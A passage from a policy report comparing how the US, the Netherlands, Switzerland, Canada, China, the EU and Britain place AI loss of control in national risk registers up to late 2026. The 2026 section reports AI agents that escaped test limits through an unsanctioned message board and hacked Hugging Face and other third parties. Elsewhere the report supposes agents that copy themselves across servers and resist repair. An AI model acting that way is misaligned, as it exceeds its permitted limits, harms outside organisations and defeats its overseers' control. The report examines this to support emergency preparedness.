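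Willis and colleagues at RAND instead marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody could define the pathways to a catastrophe. That goes too far, since a planner can work out how to distribute food during a long power cut without knowing why the power failed. Willis and colleagues also recommended testing strategies against many plausible scenarios, and named AI as a risk that especially needed this. But they advised governments to develop specific plans where the evidence is adequate, and by their own account the evidence on AI was not.

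### The National Risk Register

On 18 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). It called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, by 13 November 2025. The national security adviser, then Michael Waltz, had to coordinate the work. Waltz left the post in May.

The order calls for a register that quantifies "natural and malign" risks to national infrastructure, its related systems and their users. According to PolicyRisk's *New Order Empowers States to Tackle Cyber Threats and Wildfires Efficiently*, the figures are meant to guide the intelligence agencies, investment by companies and states, and the federal budget. On paper, the American register is tied more closely to spending than Britain's is.

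The terms don't fit advanced AI very well. An AI-assisted cyber attack on a power company is clearly a malign risk to infrastructure, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control by accident is neither natural nor malign. Officials would have to stretch the wording to include it. They would also have to quantify the risk, which RAND had just concluded nobody could do reliably.

There was still no sign of a published register in early December 2026, so nobody outside government can tell whether it exists or whether it includes AI. Officials may have finished it and kept it secret, but then the companies and states that were supposed to use the figures would need another way to get them.

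The order also asked for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. On 30 June 2026, more than a year after the order, Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026) described the strategy's release. The strategy shifts federal effort from preparing for every possible threat to addressing the risks that officials consider most significant.

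The order had already set that direction. According to MeriTalk's *Trump National Resilience Strategy Pushing Risk Management to States*, it aimed to replace an "all-hazards" approach to infrastructure with a "risk-informed" one. An all-hazards planner prepares for consequences such as a long blackout, whatever causes them, which gives some protection against dangers nobody has listed. A risk-informed planner can spend money more efficiently, but only on risks that somebody has identified and ranked. AI could receive less money under the second approach simply because officials can't quantify its risk.

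### Rivals, misuse and the end of Global Trends

American intelligence analysts had identified loss of control as a risk before Congress acted. In March 2021 the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, the first report in its long-range series to describe existential risk. It gave "runaway AI" as one example of a danger people might create. The Senate committee cited the report when it explained why the Act was needed. The report therefore helped to produce a legal duty, which the British scans had not done.

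The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment has a different purpose, which is mainly to tell Congress and the public about hostile states and groups. The March 2025 edition presents AI largely as a contest with China, and judges that China has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also covers misuse, such as the Chinese military's probable plans to use language models for deception and fake news. It has no section on AI as a danger in itself, but this doesn't show that the analysts thought loss of control unlikely, because an assessment organised around adversaries could leave out a disaster that doesn't involve one.

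*Global Trends* was broad enough to cover AI catastrophe, but the series ended. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, as part of a plan to shrink her office. Her office said a draft of the next edition violated professional standards for analysis and pushed a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. It didn't publish the draft, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

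Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, agreed that the office needed reform but said he had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out, because she had politicised intelligence herself. He was criticising the whole reorganisation, not this closure in particular. The closure left the government without a public report that had already raised the possibility of runaway AI.

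### What the law changed

Under the Act, a government-funded team had to consider AI alongside nuclear war and explain its reasoning in public, even where it thought the danger was remote. Earlier American practice, including the national risk assessment of 2011, had not achieved this.

The government might have studied AI anyway after ChatGPT came out. In October 2023 President Biden ordered departments to assess the risks AI posed to critical infrastructure, with no need for a new law. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The duty to assess global catastrophic risk is set by law, so it stays in force until Congress repeals it.

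The law was much weaker on what should follow the assessment. The version that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved in August 2022 would have made the president set up a committee within 90 days, co-chaired by one of the president's senior representatives and including the director of national intelligence. The president would also have had to give Congress an unclassified report, publish the strategy, and report separately on whether the government could keep functioning through each catastrophe.

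The final Act dropped all of those requirements. Congress left the work with Homeland Security and FEMA, and gave the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The department isn't bound by RAND's findings either, since they don't necessarily reflect its official opinion or policy. The assessment included a chapter on AI, but no department became responsible for preparing for an AI catastrophe.

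The next assessment under the law isn't due until December 2033. Unless officials update the current one before then, it will still rest mainly on research published before the autumn of 2023.

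## 2022 to 2026: how other governments classify AI

Britain lists AI as a chronic risk, and the American assessment treats it as a possible global catastrophe whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Other governments have classified it differently. Dutch analysts called one use of AI a "latent threat". Canadian foresight staff asked volunteers to score an AI disruption. China's president wants to bring AI into the emergency response system, and the European Union has promised to assess all its risks and threats.

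### Who scores risks in the Netherlands

The Dutch system is close to the British one, except that the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), set up in 2010, writes and scores each scenario instead of the responsible ministry. Seven organisations form its core: the public health institute, the applied research organisation TNO, the Clingendael Institute for international relations, an economic research firm, the civilian and military intelligence services, and a government research centre. They share responsibility for the content and bring in experts from universities, companies and regional emergency services.

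The network isn't fully independent, because the government's counterterrorism and security coordinator commissions its work. But the analysts can write a scenario about a risk without a ministry first taking responsibility for it. They also let ministers decide which risks to tackle first.

Experts scored more than 60 scenarios in nine themes for ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*. They met in January and February 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. The analysts left the scenarios unchanged after the invasion because any change would have required another round of expert meetings.

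The experts judge impact on six national interests: territorial security, physical safety, the economy, the natural environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. These break down into 18 criteria, including deaths, costs, disruption of daily life, damage to democratic institutions and harm to the integrity of digital infrastructure. The experts rate each criterion from A to E, and a C or higher for any interest counts as disruption of society.

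| Class | Likelihood over five years | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 0.05 per cent | Under 10 | Under €50 million |
| B | 0.05–0.5 per cent | 10–100 | Up to €500 million |
| C | 0.5–5 per cent | 100–1,000 | Up to €5 billion |
| D | 5–50 per cent | 1,000–10,000 | Up to €50 billion |
| E | 50–100 per cent | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

Most thresholds on the Dutch scale are ten times the one below, while Britain's likelihood thresholds rise by a factor of five. The Dutch scale separates large disasters better, because it puts 2,000 deaths and 20,000 deaths in different classes, while Britain gives both its top score. It is worse at detecting moderate changes in likelihood, since a rise from 6 to 45 per cent would change the British score but not the Dutch class.

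The lowest likelihood class has no minimum, so experts can use it for scenarios that they don't consider plausible and have no concrete indications of. At the unlikely end of the 2022 chart, the analysts plotted Islamic State seizing power in Morocco and the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Neither scenario would easily have met Britain's older entry test.

Analysts could therefore easily apply the Dutch method to loss of control. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operators' control inside a large cloud company, and hospitals across the country lose access to patient records for a week. If 150 people died and the damage came to €2 billion, the event would score a C on both measures, and it would also be scored for its effects on digital infrastructure and daily life. Experts who doubted that it was possible could put it in the lowest likelihood class. This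 example is an inference from the published method, and the 2022 assessment contains no such scenario.

### AI as a latent threat

None of the nine themes or their 32 categories is about AI. The analysts mention it under cyber threats, where they list advanced AI-driven attacks and quantum computers that could break encryption as latent threats. The supporting study, ANV's *Themarapportage cyberdreigingen*, covers the AI attacks in about a page.

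ANV defines a latent threat as one that has no major impact now but could have one in 10 to 20 years. It may be a slow trend or a series of small events that add up. It often has a tipping point, after which the problem is very hard to fix, and people may only recognise it in hindsight. The analysts describe latent threats in words and don't score them. They do the same for "wildcards", which are conceivable but less plausible events with uncertain and probably severe consequences.

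A latent threat is much like a British chronic risk, but it usefully adds the idea of a tipping point, where a slow problem can suddenly become an emergency. The Dutch analysts also discuss latent threats in the same reports as their scored scenarios.

The idea would suit a gradual loss of control to AI. In their chapter on the economy, the analysts describe foreign takeovers and supply contracts that each benefit the companies involved and do little harm individually, but together can leave the country dependent on a foreign power. Companies and ministries that hand over one task at a time to AI could become dependent on it in the same way. The analysts didn't make that comparison, and the AI threat they named involves people using AI to attack.

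Timing explains much of the omission, since the experts met about ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The way the analysts chose threats probably contributed too, because they reviewed existing analyses, asked experts in their network and looked at recent disasters. A national-scale AI accident had never happened and featured little in earlier analyses, so only the experts could have suggested it.

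In the British case, the lack of a lead department seemed to be part of the problem. The Dutch analysts didn't need a lead department and still wrote no AI scenario. A 2022 assessment is only a weak test, but it suggests that taking scenario writing away from ministries isn't enough to get AI onto a register.

The experts gave low impact ratings to most of the cyber scenarios they scored. ANV gave three reasons: providers have a commercial motive to repair their systems quickly, users often have backups, and the internet's decentralised design keeps many failures local. The analysts also warned that the knock-on effects of a digital failure are extremely hard to predict. The three reasons make sense for a broken system, but they would be less reassuring if an AI agent had copied itself to other companies' servers, because the provider might be unable to stop it despite wanting to.

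### What the Dutch have added since 2022

The same network also does horizon scanning. For ANV's *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2024), teams searched for developments since the 2022 assessment, interviewed specialists, and met to discuss which developments in one theme might affect another. The analysts explicitly tied this edition to the risk assessment and the national security strategy, unlike their scans from 2018 to 2020. British officials had planned no such link for their new technology scanning in 2021.

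AI comes first among the technologies in the 2024 analysis. The analysts describe a "predictability problem", meaning that people can't always tell what an AI system will do. Somebody may have tampered with its data, its reasoning may be hard to inspect, or it may meet a situation unlike anything in its training. Their examples are military, such as a missile defence system that ignores a threat or a weapon that attacks the wrong target. They call "meaningful human control" an important concept in defence and security. In the chapter on robots, they note a long-standing worry about whether people can still control increasingly autonomous machines.

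That is closer to loss of control than anything in the AI chapter of Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis a year later. But the Dutch analysts saw unpredictability partly as an obstacle to adoption. They worried at least as much that people would lose trust in unpredictable systems and that the armed forces would then fall behind in using AI. The Dutch had connected their scan to their risk register, but the analysts stressed that the trend analysis "is not a risk assessment" and didn't change any likelihood or impact scores.

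In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) released a separate study, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). It is organised by the same national interests as the risk assessment and covers AI in warfare, hackers' use of language models and dependence on large technology companies. In the covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), the minister of justice and security gives the main finding, that AI is very likely strengthening existing threats. British officials had reached much the same view of generative AI a year earlier. This view gives analysts in either country little reason to write a separate AI scenario.

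The most recent Dutch statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (June 2026), goes a little further. It lists AI systems that behave unpredictably and raise questions about human control, next to AI-driven cyber attacks and disinformation. It also confirms that the 2022 risk analysis, whose scores predate ChatGPT, remains the framework for the whole government. ANV's English *Publications* list has no later risk assessment.

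### Switzerland's two lists

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) first catalogues hazards, then separately assesses how likely and how severe they would be. A hazard qualifies for the catalogue if it is relevant to civil protection and either could in principle occur in Switzerland or could significantly affect the country.

BABS's *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023) gives examples of events under each hazard but doesn't rank them by likelihood or severity. The office explains that the same hazard can range from an everyday event to a disaster, so any ranking depends on the scenario, which officials choose later, in the national risk analysis.

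To move a hazard from the catalogue to the analysis, officials select it, write a scenario, assess the scenario and place it on a risk matrix. They then collect the work in a dossier, which, according to BABS (2023), contains a definition, examples, the factors that influence the hazard, the scenario, the assessment and the sources. The latest analysis came out in March 2026 and has 44 dossiers, according to a press release on save.ch. BABS's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) is meant for the federal government, the cantons, local councils and the operators of critical infrastructure.

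The catalogue sets a much lower bar than Britain's old entry test. In 2023 the British science office found that nobody could rule out an existential threat from AI. That finding wouldn't have passed the old test, but it appears to be enough for a list of things that are possible in principle. This is an inference, and a hazard in the catalogue doesn't necessarily get a scenario.

So the selection step matters most for a new danger, but the Swiss *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (BABS, 2026) has only one page on identifying and selecting hazards, compared with 25 on evaluating them and presenting the results.

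Swiss civil protection also has a horizon scan that covers AI. *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, examines 12 trends. AI shares a chapter with big data, and drones and autonomous robots have a separate chapter. The other trends include climate adaptation, urbanisation and growing dependence on imported supplies.

### Canada's survey

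Canada keeps foresight and risk assessment separate. The public safety ministry's first public National Risk Profile, from 2023, focused on earthquakes, floods and wildfires, so it has no AI scenario. Canada's scored AI entry comes from Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight organisation.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) describes 35 possible disruptions to society, the economy, the environment, politics and health, each written in the present tense as if it had already happened. Staff drew the list from published research, expert interviews, conversations with policymakers, workshops and their own earlier work, according to a government answer to Parliament on openparliament.ca.

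About 500 unpaid volunteers from inside and outside government then answered a survey. For each disruption, they judged how likely it was, how much impact it would have, when it could occur, and which other disruptions would become more likely if it happened.

Policy Horizons Canada ranked the disruptions by combined likelihood and impact. "Artificial Intelligence runs wild" came sixth and was expected in six years, around 2030, as KION546 reported. Cyber attacks that disable critical infrastructure came fourth and were expected in four years. AI also contributes to the top-ranked disruption, "People cannot tell what is true and what is not", because it can produce realistic and divisive content.

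The magazine Canadian Government Executive (2025) also printed separate rankings for likelihood and impact. AI is among the ten most likely disruptions but not the ten with the highest impact. World war and a civil war in the United States are on the impact list, but neither made the combined top ten.

This is almost the reverse of how people usually describe an AI catastrophe, as unlikely but extremely severe. This is probably because the scenario, despite its title, is mainly about AI spreading faster than society can understand it and regulators can keep up. Respondents could reasonably think that very likely and still expect the country to cope. They weren't asked about a system that nobody can switch off, so we can't tell from their answers how likely they thought that was.

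The numbers are also weak evidence of what Canadians or AI researchers think, because they come from volunteers who included the organisation's own colleagues and contacts. The ranking doesn't separate likely nuisances from unlikely disasters, a distinction planners need. Even if everyone agreed on the expected date, it would be six years away, just outside a register that looks five years ahead.

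The survey produced a likelihood, an impact and a date for an AI disruption that had no historical record. A risk assessor could use those answers as a first guess, with a wide range of uncertainty. Policy Horizons didn't have to find a responsible ministry first, but the drawback is that its report doesn't put any ministry in charge of the sixth-ranked disruption.

### China grades emergencies by harm

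China's system is built around emergency response. The country's Emergency Response Law (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or could cause serious harm to society, and needs emergency measures. It divides emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, which concern public safety and order.

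Officials grade emergencies in the first three classes on four levels, from ordinary to especially serious, based on how much harm an event does, how far it spreads and similar factors. Grading doesn't require an estimate of likelihood, which assessors elsewhere have found the hardest number to produce for AI.

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the 2005 arrangements. According to Xinhua's text of the plan, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, officials should keep the worst case and the most extreme conditions in mind, which is nearly the opposite of the instruction British risk owners get.

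The plan's list of accidents includes mining and factory accidents, transport accidents, oil spills, nuclear accidents, and incidents involving cyber security, network data and information security. The list doesn't mention AI, but it is open-ended. If an AI system accidentally shut down payments or electricity, the shutdown could probably count as one of these incidents without any change to the text. If officials treated it as a public order issue instead, the four grades in the law wouldn't automatically apply.

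A gradual AI harm, such as years of job losses, would not meet the legal definition because it isn't sudden. This is much the same distinction that Britain makes between acute and chronic risks.

The national plan isn't a statute, but it governs how the central leadership handles the most serious emergencies and guides the response in the rest of the country. Lower levels of government also build on it. In July 2025, the Gansu provincial government's *甘肃省突发事件应急预案管理实施办法* (2025) cited the national plan, together with the law, as a basis for its own rules on emergency plans for the province, cities, counties, towns and villages, and for companies and public institutions. If the central government added AI accidents to the national plan by name, the change could eventually reach all of these plans, but it wouldn't by itself oblige an AI company to test its models.

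At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025), which quotes him, suggests how to do this. It looks at frontier safety policies, in which AI developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability will need.

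The paper argues that such policies closely match the stages of China's emergency system that come before a disaster, and so could help put AI preparedness into practice. That seems right for prevention and early warning, where a failed test could trigger action long before anyone could calculate a probability. Such policies would help less once a system was out of control. Seven months after Xi's speech, researchers were still proposing how the early stages might work, which suggests that officials had not yet decided.

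### The European Union's promised assessment

The EU depends mostly on its members' national assessments. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (March 2025) acknowledges that an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their knock-on effects "is missing". It also describes EU crisis management as mostly reactive, with too little use of foresight and early warning. The strategy's key actions include a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats and a crisis dashboard for decision-makers.

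Officials planned to produce the assessment in 2026. There was no sign of a published version in early December, so it is too soon to say how it will classify AI or whether the public will see it.

It might draw on two related documents. The first is a study of 47 current and emerging risks, written to give the strategy a scientific basis. According to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*, the study specifically examines low-probability, high-impact events, a category in which many people would place an AI catastrophe. The second is the Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), which member states' representatives sent to ministers in July. It assesses the EU's "strategic environment", so, judging by its title, it is closer to an intelligence threat assessment than to a register of all hazards.

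Politics could limit how the Commission uses the result. Preparedness is mainly a national responsibility, and BST Europe counts only eight member states in favour of a stronger EU role. Some governments worry about the Commission exceeding its powers, and others lack the resources for planning on this scale. Even if an EU assessment included loss of control, each country might still decide for itself whether to prepare for it.

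The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. It does not give a scenario to the authorities that would have to deal with an emergency.

### The entries side by side

The table adds the British and American entries for comparison.

| Government | Document | Category given to AI | Loss of control named? | Scored? | Who judges |
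|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | National Risk Assessment, 2022 | Latent threat, as AI-driven cyber attacks | No | No | ANV and outside experts |
| Netherlands | National Security Trend Analysis, 2024 | Technology to watch | Partly, as unpredictability and human control | No | ANV |
| Switzerland | Trend analysis to 2035, 2024 | One of 12 trends, with big data | Not among the 12 trends | Separate from the scored hazards | ETH Zurich researchers |
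| Canada | Disruptions on the Horizon, 2024 | One of 35 disruptions | In the title only | Yes, for likelihood, impact and timing | About 500 volunteers |
| China | National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Not on the list of accidents; cyber and data incidents are closest | Not on the list of accidents | Emergencies graded by harm, not likelihood | Central government sets the grades |
| European Union | Comprehensive assessment, planned for 2026 | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | European Commission leads |
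| Britain | Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Chronic risk | No | No | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science |
| United States | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, 2024 | Global catastrophic risk | Yes | Likelihood "deeply uncertain" | RAND, for Homeland Security |

In these documents, the analysts who discuss loss of human control over AI don't estimate how likely it is, partly because evidence is thin. The one survey that scored an AI disruption did not cover loss of control. But experts can score a risk without past cases. The Dutch experts used only their judgement to score a nuclear war between two Middle Eastern states that had never fought one.

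The comparison is less fair because the assessments were made at different times. The Dutch experts scored the risks in early 2022, when hardly any government was thinking about AI agents, while British officials published their chronic risks more than two years after ChatGPT was released. A country can appear complacent mainly because its next edition isn't due yet. Governments may also know more than they publish. The two Dutch intelligence services belong to the network that writes the public assessment, and they could have examined loss of control in classified work.

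## 2026: Britain's register, the AI agent incidents and the Prime Minister's warning

On 20 February 2026 MPs put three written questions to ministers about AI and national security. One asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis pointed to the list of chronic risks and said that the science department kept a separate AI risk register, which included such scenarios.

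### The science department's AI risk register

According to Jarvis, the register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" that could affect Britain, across national security, defence, the economy and society. The department hasn't published it. Jarvis didn't say how many risks it contains, how officials score them, or who outside the department can read it.

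Before Jarvis's answer, public documents suggested that no ministry was responsible for writing a loss-of-control scenario. By February 2026 one ministry had more than one, since Jarvis used the plural. Officials draw on departments' own registers when they choose risks for the national list, so these scenarios could have been considered for the classified NSRA. The department may never have proposed one, it may have proposed one that was rejected, or the NSRA may already contain one.

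The "central risk function" that the government promised in 2023 may have become the register, though this is a guess based on their similar purposes.

For an emergency planner, a departmental register is a poor substitute for the national one. Local resilience forums plan from the NSRA, and their members would have to keep working during an AI emergency. They can't plan for the science department's scenarios if they can't see them. A secret register works well enough for officials who write AI policy or decide which dangers to research.

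The second question was how the science department defined loss of control, and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied on 5 March without answering either part. He wrote that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously. He said the AI Security Institute was studying the abilities that could help a model evade human control, and models' tendency to take actions their developers didn't intend. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals.

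The missing definition matters because the term covers very different events. One official might use it to mean an AI agent that ignores a shutdown command at one company, and another to mean a country that has handed over so many decisions to AI that it can't take them back. The first could happen in an afternoon, while the second might take 20 years. If two departments use the term differently, they can't compare their scores or tell whether their plans cover the same emergency. The science department may well have had an internal definition, since it would be hard to write a scenario without one.

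The third question was whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Narayan described the institute's work to make evaluations more rigorous, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. A few days earlier, Baroness Lloyd of Effra had answered a question about businesses that use autonomous AI agents. She said people must be more thoughtful about how they deploy AI as they delegate more complex and sensitive tasks to it. Ministers discussed the danger and listed the research on it, but none said how large they thought it was.

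In June, a few weeks before the new risk register came out, the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios for AI in 2030 with five new ones. As with the earlier set, no department had to turn any of them into a register entry.

### The register of 14 July

The 2026 register has 95 entries, six more than the 2025 edition. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), accounts for the increase with seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. But the announcement and the official guide to the register name eight new entries between them, so officials may count one as a revision of an older risk.

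| New entry | Type | Named as new in the announcement | Named as new in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attack | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attack | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Attack | Yes | No |
| Interference in democracy | Hostile interference | Yes | Yes |
| Digital resilience failure | Accident or system failure | Yes | Yes |
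| Disruption of data infrastructure | Accident or system failure | No | Yes |
| Damage to the gas transmission network | Accident | No | Yes |
| Disruption of the criminal justice system | Disruption of a public service | No | Yes |

The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber attack entries to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention. In its guide, the government says it monitors how AI affects the listed risks. Its one example is that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to launch.

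Neither document lists an AI event. The closest entry is digital resilience failure, which officials based on the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. It scores 4 for both impact and likelihood on the guide's grid, the same as severe space weather.

The main cyber attack entry has the same likelihood score but an impact of only 3. The comparison is rough, because attacks and accidents have different assessment periods and some dots are averages. Still, the register seems to rate an unintended software failure as potentially more damaging than many deliberate attacks. An official who wanted to propose adding an AI accident to the register could now cite a scored entry that involves no human attacker.

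That entry wouldn't fully cover AI agents, though. Engineers can study a faulty update on a disk and remove it without resistance, but an AI agent might keep acting during the repair, move to other computers or undo the engineers' work. Risk owners can add a scenario if it would require substantially different planning, and this looks like such a case.

Officials kept AI itself on the list of chronic risks. Under the guide, risk owners "must" give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect acute events, but it isn't clear whether this duty was new in 2026 or restated an older one. Jarvis (2026) had used a softer word for a related task in March, writing in *National Security* that policy makers were "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks.

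If officials enforce the duty, it could improve planning for AI misuse and some AI accidents. The owner of the power outage entry, for example, would have to consider whether an AI agent could cause a blackout or make one last longer. Hospitals would then prepare for that blackout whatever its cause. But the duty falls on the owners of acute risks, who consider AI only as a contributor to events already on the list and don't have to work out how to stop the AI system itself.

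The new police entry shows that the public list can lag behind the secret NSRA. Material on police resilience published by the UK Parliament describes a cyber attack on police systems as a risk that officials were adding to the NSRA but that was "not yet in the public version". In the scenario, malicious software spreads across national and local systems, and police forces have to disconnect from their core systems to contain it. Officers lose access to intelligence, and prosecutions suffer. An AI scenario could also be in the NSRA but not yet published.

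The Cabinet Office also announced the largest home defence exercise in decades. It will take place in 2027 and test how the government copes with hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. The exact scenario is classified. It could well involve AI, but probably as a weapon used by human attackers.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The summer's AI incidents had no hostile state or criminal gang behind them. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September from Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, summarises the best-known case. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

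Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's centre for AI standards, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. The Reuters reports he links to date from 28 July to 5 August, and one headline says that Anthropic's models accessed three companies. All of these reports appeared at least two weeks after the register.

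After these incidents, officials had some of the evidence that earlier proposals would have lacked. The incidents had dates and real victims, and the systems had exceeded the limits their developers set. But there were too few cases to calculate a rate. They also happened during tests, some designed to measure hacking skill, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work would break into another company.

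The known harm was also much too small for a national register. Impact level 1 starts at one death or a cost in the millions of pounds, and neither Onwurah nor Taylor reports anything on that scale. The incidents are better described as near misses, and in 2012 the Blackett panel had urged departments to learn from near misses.

Onwurah asked Narayan, by then minister for AI, what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, and whether companies had to report such events. She also asked how confident the government was in companies' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

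The government had already begun to shift its position on testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in early August it left open the possibility of putting pre-release AI testing into law.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, gave more immediate advice on 20 August, summarised in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). It warned that agents can do things nobody intended or approved, and that the risk grows with their autonomy. It told organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. This is sensible advice for companies that use agents, but it gives emergency planners little help with what to do if a shutdown fails.

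### October: incident response and near misses

On 12 October the government announced it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the NCSC and the AI Security Institute were looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also consider how companies could identify and report near misses, and how everyone could learn from them quickly.

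The near-miss work could matter most for a future register. Planners have no record of national AI disasters, but they could collect smaller failures and look for patterns. A useful report would describe what the agent was trying to do, which safeguard failed, how long people took to notice and what finally stopped it. Planners writing a scenario could use those facts to judge whether it is realistic to assume that engineers will regain control within a day. This list is an inference about what planners would need, because officials had yet to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

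The government also briefly described loss of control in public, which Narayan hadn't done in March. It said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This description is narrower than the gradual handover of decisions to AI, and it suits an acute scenario because an official could say when the evasion starts and who has to respond.

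Another sentence in the announcement supports a separate entry even more directly. The Cabinet Office wrote that an incident with AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the major incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. Under the older entry rules, officials could reject a scenario if an existing one already captured its consequences, but the government had now said publicly that existing arrangements might not be enough.

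Most of the announcement was about cyber defence. Two pilots using AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers wanted to extend the pilots. Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. On incidents with agents, however, the government mostly committed to explore and consider measures, so in mid-October it was still working out what a response plan should contain.

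### The letter and statement of 30 November

Seven weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the warning himself. He had asked the AI Security Institute (2026) to publish the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which it had sent him the day before. In it, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed him on the growing risks.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes passages that are unusually direct for official advice. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute wrote that, as a result, AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. It added that current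 safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems.

The institute mainly judges that something could happen on the current course, and the quoted passages give no probability or date, so a risk owner can't convert them directly into a register score. But they come from the government's own specialists, who test these models and acknowledge their uncertainty. A risk owner could use the passages to justify an expert estimate with a very wide range, which the NSRA's confidence rating allows.

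In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called this a "dangerous tipping point" and said that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and set out four principles for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
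- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants countries to agree on these through a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

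The domestic measures were mainly about cyber attacks. A week earlier an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

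Burnham's statement doesn't mention the National Risk Register. It covers two dangers that call for different plans. The first is an attacker who uses AI, who can be caught or deterred, and the register already has entries for such attacks. The second is an AI system that nobody can control, which is the subject of the institute's letter. Burnham's answer to the letter was mostly international agreement and independent testing.

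Even the existing cyber entries may need new scores. The Straits Times reports Burnham's claim that November had more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, which would be more than six times their monthly average. Each likelihood threshold on the register is five times the one below it, so a sixfold rise in the chance of a listed attack would usually raise its likelihood score by at least one.

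However, the figure doesn't prove that any score should change. Only some attacks are AI-assisted, one month could be exceptional, and better detection could explain part of the rise. The register also scores the worst plausible version of an attack, while most of the incidents in Burnham's count were probably much smaller.

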